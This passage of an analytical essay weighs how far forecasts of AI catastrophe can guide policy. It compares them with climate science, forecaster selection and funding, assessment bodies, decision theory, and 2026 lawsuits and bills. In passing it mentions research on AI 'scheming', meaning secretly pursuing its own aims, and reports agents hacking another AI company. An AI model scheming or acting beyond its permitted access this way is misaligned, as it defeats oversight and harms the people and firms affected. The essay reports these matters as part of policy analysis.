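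Ember relies on Geraci (2008), a scholar of religion, for the religious parallel. *Apocalyptic AI* argues that early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thinkers felt alienated from the world, longed for a heavenly new one and expected to live there in purified bodies. Geraci found the same pattern in popular books on robotics and AI, whose writers disliked the limits of the body and looked forward to copying their minds into machines and living for ever in a virtual world. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) describes a similar dream among today's technologists.

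This pattern fits the optimists better than the people Ember is criticizing. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that a superintelligence would kill everyone, including those who saw it coming. An idea's origins are also a poor guide to whether it is true. Isaac Newton spent years studying biblical prophecy, and nobody rejects his mechanics for that reason. Even the long list of failed prophecies is weaker evidence than it looks, as Ember partly recognizes, because nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of extinction.

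Someone who had worked on climate for almost ten years replied that environmentalism also has a strong apocalyptic streak, which scholars such as Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky had studied. The commenter argued that it would be a mistake to lower one's estimate for AI alone, because many intermediate predictions have come true both in climate science and about the speed of AI progress, and neither field has yet seen its catastrophe. Ember answered that melting glaciers and longer fire seasons already look apocalyptic, and that climate change is a process, whereas an AI catastrophe, like the biblical apocalypse, is a single event.

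The commenter had the better argument. Another reader noted that most climate scientists do not predict human extinction, at least in their official work. Ember was comparing the well-tested part of climate science with the untested part of AI forecasting. AI forecasters have a weaker record on intermediate predictions than climate scientists because they have both overestimated and underestimated progress, but this mixed record still differs from that of a preacher whose predictions have all failed. Ember accepted that the risk was somewhat more credible because recent forecasts had underestimated AI.

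### The comparison with denial

In *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, asked whether AI companies might cast doubt on superintelligence to avoid regulation. Tobacco companies had done this with the evidence that smoking causes cancer. From the 1950s, they told politicians and the public that the science was unresolved, which implied that governments had no reason to regulate. Industries and their political allies later used the same tactic on acid rain and global warming.

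Baum thought spreading doubt could work even better with AI. Many AI experts also build AI, which he compared to having agronomists who grow tobacco study whether it causes cancer. Some AI companies also control what much of the public reads. Since intelligence has no equivalent of the simple physics behind the greenhouse effect, scientists are less likely to reach a consensus that would end the doubt.

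In 2018 he found only hints of such a campaign. Some academics seemed to play down superintelligence to protect their field's reputation and funding, and a few technology executives who dismissed it had reason to fear regulation. But sceptics were not buying advertisements, and only two of 45 projects working on AGI dismissed concerns about its risks. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. But its supporters argue mainly about jobs and competition with China, and much less about whether superintelligence is possible.

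Baum distinguishes political from honest scepticism by purpose. An honest sceptic wants to understand the subject better, and every science needs such people. A political sceptic wants some other result, such as weaker regulation. Outsiders can rarely see a person's purpose, and one person may have both purposes, so it is more practical to check whether the sceptic did the analysis before reaching the conclusion. An honest sceptic doesn't become dishonest when a company quotes them for its own ends.

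Baum takes no position on whether the sceptics are right about superintelligence. People who call them deniers assume that the danger is already as well established as the link between smoking and cancer. The tobacco precedent doesn't support that assumption, because tobacco companies were disputing studies of thousands of smokers, and nobody has studied a superintelligence.

### Who becomes a forecaster, and who pays

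Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how people who worry about AI catastrophe come to share their beliefs. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), they argue that groups interested in effective altruism, the far future and existential risk have merged into one community, which its members sustain through web forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. These activities both recruit people and produce knowledge. For example, a student may encounter the ideas in a reading group, follow the debate on a forum and then take a job applying them.

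Narayanan and Kapoor cite this work in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* and suspect it helps explain high estimates. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and their colleagues then reinforce the belief. Narayanan and Kapoor write that claiming a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment in the safety community. They also think worry about AI draws people into forecasting.

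Selection of this kind can raise an average a great deal even if everyone is sincere. Suppose that 900 people out of 1,000 put the risk at 1% and the other 100 put it at 20%, so the average is 2.9%. If 5% of the first group and 50% of the second take up forecasting, the forecasters' average is

(45 × 1% + 50 × 20%) / 95 = 11%

That is almost four times the average of the whole thousand, and nobody has changed their mind.

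There is some evidence for this. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, about 42% of the experts said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and the experts gave much higher probabilities of extinction. But the same pattern would appear if people studied the risk, became worried and then looked for others who shared the worry. Selection into the safety community also cannot easily explain the median answer of 5% in the large survey by Grace and colleagues, who chose AI researchers by where they had published.

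Narayanan and Kapoor leave out the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they put the burden of proof on advocates of restrictions. But selection can also lead to underestimates. For example, someone who expects AI to kill everyone is less likely to take a job building it, so the staff of AI companies may be unusually optimistic.

Money may also affect which views people hear. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has spent more than $205 million since January 2024 on groups preparing for transformative AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. Many researchers and grant-makers live in the same few cities, and some are close friends or married to each other. Most of Transformer's interviewees thought people handled these ties in good faith, but people in a small circle can still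 mistake their shared opinions for established facts.

AI companies have more direct interests. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff search draft papers for unflattering implications, which affects what researchers are willing to work on. A former OpenAI researcher said the company sets "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for discussion of its downsides.

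It is harder to say which forecasts the AI companies' interests favour. Tobacco companies denied that their product was dangerous, whereas AI companies often advertise the danger of theirs and then say they are the right people to build it safely. Baum anticipated this and compared it to "greenwashing". The writer Adam Becker, quoted by Religion News Service, says people who predict destruction by superintelligence serve the same interests as people who expect it to solve every problem. If both predictions help the companies, a reader can't use their interests to decide between them. A warning that reduces a company's sales or delays a product is better evidence of what its leaders believe than one that accompanies a product launch.

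### When the forecaster matters

Suppose a reader puts the chance of some danger at 10%, and a researcher then warns of it. If the researcher was three times as likely to give the warning if the danger is real as if it is not, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. If the reader then learns that the researcher would have given the same warning either way, the estimate returns to 10%. It does not fall to zero, because the warning is not evidence for or against the danger.

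Facts about forecasters matter most when a forecast depends on their judgement, as the published probabilities of AI catastrophe do. One organizer of an essay contest on AI told the blogger Klee that giving a probability for AGI by 2043 was less scientific than the IPCC's work and more like "thoughtfully explaining your bets." Anyone deciding whether to rely on such a forecast should want to know who made it, who pays them and what kind of person tends to make such forecasts.

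A forecaster's interests matter less when readers can check the evidence. In 2023 Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared the global warming projections that ExxonMobil's scientists made between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63 and 83% of the projections were accurate, even though the company publicly cast doubt on climate models for much of that time. Readers who dismissed the projections because they came from an oil company would have rejected mostly accurate forecasts.

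Knowing about a bias can also show researchers what to check. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) recounts how Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching sign language to a chimpanzee called Washoe in the 1960s, enchanting the press and many scientists. Herbert Terrace later trained another chimp, Nim, and hoped to take him to Africa as an interpreter for wild chimpanzees. But when Terrace recorded every exchange between Nim and his trainers and counted the signs, he found that Nim was mostly imitating the trainers, and funding for the whole field then disappeared.

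The paper warns that most research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, comes from a small, close-knit group who expect AGI soon and may read too much into a model's behaviour. This is a good reason to ask for control experiments and careful counts, but not to assume their results. The researchers' affection for their chimpanzees didn't prove that the animals lacked language, and Terrace himself had hoped to find that they had it.

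Once someone has checked a result properly, readers learn almost nothing more about its reliability from its author's motives. Motives still matter when a company publishes selectively, because readers can't check a study that its lawyers have withheld. If OpenAI does publish good news more readily than bad, its published results could all be correct and still give an overly optimistic impression.

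### Who checks the assessments

Most people will never check an AI forecast or a climate model themselves, so they depend on institutions to do it. The IPCC has the most elaborate procedure. Governments and observer organizations nominate authors, who work unpaid. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments on the second. Review editors make sure the authors respond to every comment, and the IPCC publishes the comments with the replies. For the 2021 report on climate physics, 234 authors responded to more than 78,000 comments. Governments then approved the summary line by line, and the authors could object to any wording that misstated the science.

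| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1988 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Writers | Hundreds of volunteer scientists | About 100 experts under one chair | 40 members |
| Final say on the wording | Governments, for the summary | The chair and writers | The panel |
| Main reports | Every six to eight years | Yearly | Yearly |

The procedure doesn't prevent every mistake. The IPCC's 2007 assessment wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, although a reviewer had questioned the claim. Climate science may also have a cultural bias toward understatement. Keynyn Brysse and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because they fear accusations of alarmism. If so, they tend to understate risks, whereas people who study catastrophes are usually suspected of exaggerating them.

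Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Yoshua Bengio, who warns publicly about superintelligence, chairs it. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominate people to an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but governments do not approve the text. The second full edition, from February 2026, is cautious about the future, which weakens the obvious argument that Bengio's role biases the report. It describes slower, steady and faster progress up to 2030 as all plausible, reports that experts disagree about loss of control, and gives no probability of catastrophe.

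The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed the 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Members serve as individuals and must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Their mandate is to summarize existing research once a year without recommending policies, beginning with a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026. These rules respond more directly to the insularity that Transformer describes than anything in the AI Safety Report's procedure does.

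Neither AI body can make up for weaknesses in the research it reviews. Much of that research comes from companies or small non-profits that post it online without peer review. Peer review might not fully correct these weaknesses either. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what can be said in mainstream computer science publications.

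Careful assessment also conflicts with speed. The IPCC's last two reports on climate physics came out almost eight years apart. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will double about 26 times in such a period, and they will grow about tenfold even between yearly reports. AI assessors can't follow the IPCC's whole procedure at that pace, but they could publish every review comment with the writers' reply. This would take little extra time and would show outsiders which objections the writers had rejected and why.

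## How much evidence a policy decision needs

Governments will have to decide what to do about a risk from AI that nobody can measure, however carefully experts assess it. They usually require less evidence for a cheap precaution than for an expensive one. With AI, people disagree about how much evidence is enough and who should have to supply it.

### Reasons the public could accept

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using estimates of the probability of extinction, because governments can force people to obey. They do not object to academics making these estimates or companies using them privately. In a liberal democracy, they argue, the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials who act on a forecast must be able to explain it to the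 people who lose out from the decision. They depend on the forecaster for that explanation, so they cannot give one if the forecaster can say only that 10% felt about right.

Their example is a limit on open models, which developers publish for anyone to download and modify. Such a limit would cost companies that build on open models a great deal and companies that sell closed ones very little, so the companies that build on open models could fairly ask for reasons.

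Narayanan and Kapoor require less evidence when less is at stake. They think forecasts of test scores or job losses can inform policy, because forecasters can build a track record on such questions and because preparing for economic disruption restricts people's freedom very little. But a forecast's usefulness still depends on how the question is worded. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the number but think it means little for policy, because parity in that question only means doing well in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

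### Whether the burden falls on one side

Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Readers of AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter that published the essay, replied that uncertainty also means the risk could be high, and one asked whether the policies shouldn't help in that case too. Another said that governments have to make trade-offs, and that any choice of priorities implies a view of what is likely, even if the person choosing won't state a probability.

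A reader on the other side objected that the essay had left out the harm of restricting AI, which might be enormous. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent 1% of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to 600,000 deaths that AI could have prevented. A one-year delay would save as many lives on average if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by about 1 in 14,000. Nobody knows whether AI could prevent that many deaths or whether a delay would reduce the risk by that much, so the benefits of AI are as hard to estimate as the dangers.

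Narayanan and Kapoor are right that governments owe people an explanation for restrictions, but developers may owe one too, because they may be imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it. Governments often make the producer supply the evidence. Since 1962, American drug companies have had to show that a new drug is safe and effective before they sell it.

But drug companies can run trials, and nobody can run a trial of a superintelligence that hasn't been built. Neither developers nor regulators could prove whether it was safe, so the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor's rule lets development continue, while the drug rule would stop it.

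Some people point out that a ban, unlike extinction, can be reversed. This is a reason to lean towards caution, though a ban also does permanent harm if people die waiting for a cure it delayed.

### Tiny probabilities and vast losses

The standard way to turn a probability into a decision is to multiply it by the size of the loss. A 10% chance of losing $1,000 counts as a loss of $100, so it is worth paying up to $100 to remove it. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that this goes wrong with extinction, because some people count the loss of everyone who might ever have lived. In 2013 Nick Bostrom put the number of future lives the Earth could support at 10¹⁶ or more. Reducing the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save an average of

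10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

or 100 million lives. Almost any precaution would pass this test. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God.

Bostrom describes the same problem in a 2009 dialogue, in which an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising a reward so large that even a minute chance of receiving it seems worth the money. Huge stakes also give weight to every other small probability, such as the chance that a ban on AI might leave people without the means to stop a pandemic that kills everyone. Nobody can say which of these tiny probabilities is larger, so multiplying them by the stakes doesn't show which policy is better.

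Most people who warn about AI do not need this argument, because they think the risk is substantial. Yudkowsky considers catastrophe likely, and even the median superforecaster's 0.38% is not tiny by safety engineering standards. A reader of the newsletter pointed out that nobody would want a critical part of a nuclear power plant to have a 1-in-10,000 chance of breaking, though engineers, unlike AI forecasters, can test the part. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that a published 1% may really be one in a million, and that officials who treat it as 1% may consider drastic measures such as stopping AI development.

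Martin Weitzman, the economist who proposed the steep climate damage curve, found a related problem with extreme warming. He argued in 2009 that limited data cannot rule out a very high climate sensitivity, so the probability of extreme warming falls only slowly as the warming gets larger. Suppose a loss of one unit of wellbeing has a 10% chance, and each doubling of the loss is half as likely as the one before. The contributions to the expected loss are

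0.1 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 + 0.025 × 4 + … = 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + …

and the sum has no limit. If each doubling were a quarter as likely, the total would be only 0.2. A cost-benefit analysis can therefore depend almost entirely on outcomes that no one has observed.

William Nordhaus replied in 2011 that the result holds only under special assumptions. Any upper limit on the loss makes the expected loss finite, but the answer then depends on where the economist sets the limit. Weitzman listed runaway computer systems among the other dangers that might need the same analysis.

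For climate change, later evidence has reduced the problem Weitzman described. Using the studies available in 2007, he put the chance of a climate sensitivity above 7 °C at about 5%. Under the IPCC's 2021 range, there is roughly the same chance of a sensitivity above 5 °C. AI researchers have no comparable evidence to rule out very high or very low estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

### What governments agreed in 1992

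The United Nations climate convention, opened for signature in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, states that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone precautions. It also states that the precautions should be cost-effective.

Climate science was already fairly strong in 1990. In its first assessment that year, the IPCC was certain that emissions were adding to the greenhouse effect and would warm the planet, and it put climate sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. But the 0.3 to 0.6 °C of warming over the previous century was no larger than natural variation might produce, and scientists did not expect to detect the human effect unequivocally for a decade or more. They understood the cause before they could clearly see its effect, whereas AI forecasters can see capabilities rising but have no tested account of how that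 would lead to catastrophe.

In 1992, governments agreed to modest commitments. They would count and report their emissions and meet regularly to review progress. Developed countries would aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, with no penalty for failing, and the United States missed that target by a wide margin. In 1995, the IPCC found a "discernible human influence" on the climate, and two years later governments adopted binding targets in the Kyoto Protocol. The targets applied only to developed countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

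The 1992 climate convention is a good precedent for measuring, reporting and reviewing AI on incomplete evidence, but a poor one for a ban, because governments accepted nothing as demanding even though physics supported the warning. It also doesn't show that modest steps are enough, since carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now about two-thirds higher than in 1992.

Governments also knew how to limit climate change. In May 2023, shortly after leaving Google, Geoffrey Hinton said that with climate change "you just stop burning carbon", whereas with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do" (Carrier Management, 2023). Giving up fossil fuels is hard, but because the remedy is known, governments can calculate what a measure would achieve. For example, halving emissions for ten years would avoid about 210 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and so prevent roughly 0.09 °C of warming.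 The nearest AI equivalent is Lifland's estimate that Anthropic's six-week pause delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, but nobody can convert that delay into a change in risk.

Stopping work on more capable AI would be as simple a remedy as no longer burning carbon. But Daniel (2023), in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*, reports that Hinton called even a pause "utterly unrealistic", because China would carry on. He wanted developers to continue but to put comparable resources into safety. In effect, he was asking them to fund the search for a remedy, which makes sense when nobody has one.

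### Acting early or acting late

The International AI Safety Report calls the problem of when to act the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early, on thin evidence, may choose measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if it waits for good evidence, it may act too late to prevent the harm. The report describes two partial solutions: safeguards that take effect when evidence of a particular danger appears, and rules that require developers to show a model is safe before they release it.

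The dilemma is worse for AI because AI changes far more than the climate does in the time it takes to pass a law. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law. Rapid change is also a problem for governments that act early. The first draft of the Act, from 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, and legislators had to add rules after such models became important.

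Sarma and colleagues think governments can avoid part of this dilemma by using forecasts as planning scenarios. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing how likely it is. They ask whether it is plausible, how much harm it would do and whether they are ready. For AI, this means first paying for things that will be useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as expert staff and facilities for testing models. Strict near-term safety rules make sense only if AGI may come soon, so officials should state that assumption and revisit it. Help for displaced workers can wait until jobs start to disappear, if governments have already built the system to deliver it.

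Sarma and colleagues also propose that governments reassess any plan that relies on advanced AI arriving late if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it automates more than half of AI research. If METR's 27-hour time horizon keeps doubling at its current rate, it will reach two working weeks in about six months. The 46% success rate of OpenAI's agents covers only research tasks lasting two to four hours, so officials who adopt the second trigger will have to specify how to measure the share of AI research that has been automated.

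Sarma and colleagues advise against having these triggers set off a response automatically, because they think people cannot specify the right threshold or response far in advance. They are probably right, but a government that has made no commitments can always find a reason to discount the latest milestone. AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to last for years, and policy changed little each time.

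### Two policies at three levels of risk

A small calculation shows when a decision depends on the disputed probability. The net benefit of a policy is

probability of catastrophe × share of the risk removed × loss − cost

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, or eight to nine years of world output. Suppose also that a testing programme would cost $20 billion and remove 5% of the risk, while a long ban on more capable AI would cost $20 trillion in lost benefits and remove half the risk. The table uses the probability estimates for this century reported earlier.

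| Probability | Who gave it | Testing programme | Long ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | Sceptics in the adversarial collaboration | +$40 billion | −$19.4 trillion |
| 3% | Median AI expert in the 2022 tournament | +$1.5 trillion | −$5 trillion |
| 20% | Concerned group in the adversarial collaboration | +$10 trillion | +$80 trillion |

Testing is worthwhile at all three levels, and at any probability above 0.04%, so sceptics and worried people can both support it without settling their argument. The ban is worthwhile only above 4%, which is between the tournament experts' 3% and the AI researchers' 5% in the large survey. Anyone who supports or opposes the ban on these grounds is relying on a probability that no one can establish.

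A robust policy may still be inadequate. If the risk is 20%, the testing programme only reduces it to 19%, and people who believe the risk is that high will not be satisfied with the programme.

The other inputs matter as much as the probability. American regulators value preventing a death at about $13 million, which would make the monetary value of losing everyone alive roughly 100 times the figure used here. The ban's benefits would then exceed its costs at any probability above about 0.04%, including the sceptics' 0.12%. But if a ban increases the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor predict, it does harm at every probability, and the most harm when the risk is high. Evidence about a ban's effects could therefore be more useful to a government than a better estimate of the risk.

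### Forecasts in court and in Congress

On 12 November 2026 four non-profits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that they want the court to bar each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best current model. The groups allege that the companies themselves assign "terrifying and intolerably high odds" to disaster. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Boston 25 News) cites as an example Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in 2025 that there was a one-in-four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly".

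In a lawsuit, such statements can show that the companies knew of a danger and went ahead, even if the numbers are wrong. They are much weaker evidence of how large the danger is. Amodei's figure is a personal judgement, and a future can go very badly without everyone dying.

The groups are suing under California's unfair competition law, which requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with harm from AI. They also cite real incidents, such as OpenAI's agents hacking the AI company Hugging Face in July. The plaintiffs need present losses to sue. They also need forecasts to justify the order they want, because the incidents so far would probably not persuade a judge to freeze a whole technology. Suing after a catastrophe would be a poor substitute because, as Athrappully notes, Anthropic itself has warned investors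 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover one.

A case like this can matter before a court rules on it. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida asked a judge in September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The request is still pending, but OpenAI said afterwards that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards.

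Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Scientists disagree widely about whether AI is an existential threat, although Sanders says they "have been clear" that it is in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The sponsors also point out, with better support, that existing models can hack into computers and automate AI research, but those abilities are stronger evidence for rules about hacking and research than for a prediction of extinction.

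Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill also outlaws any system with a "precursor" trait, defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first of the six listed traits is the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research, which the sponsors say today's models have. Prosecutors would be enforcing a ban based on a forecast with no stated probability, and its threshold would work like the automatic trip wires that Sarma and colleagues advise against.

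Opponents of the bill rely on forecasts too. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objects that a ban would sacrifice the medical breakthroughs and lower household costs that more capable AI could bring. Those benefits are no easier to measure than the risks, and a government that cited them as its reason for not restricting AI would also owe the public an explanation.

The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, but Democrats won control in November. Casar now wants a narrower law against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, and thinks some Republicans might support it. METR has begun to measure how much AI speeds up AI research, so legislators could base such a law more on present evidence than on guesses about extinction. They would first have to define recursive self-improvement, which appears in the current bill only once, without a definition.
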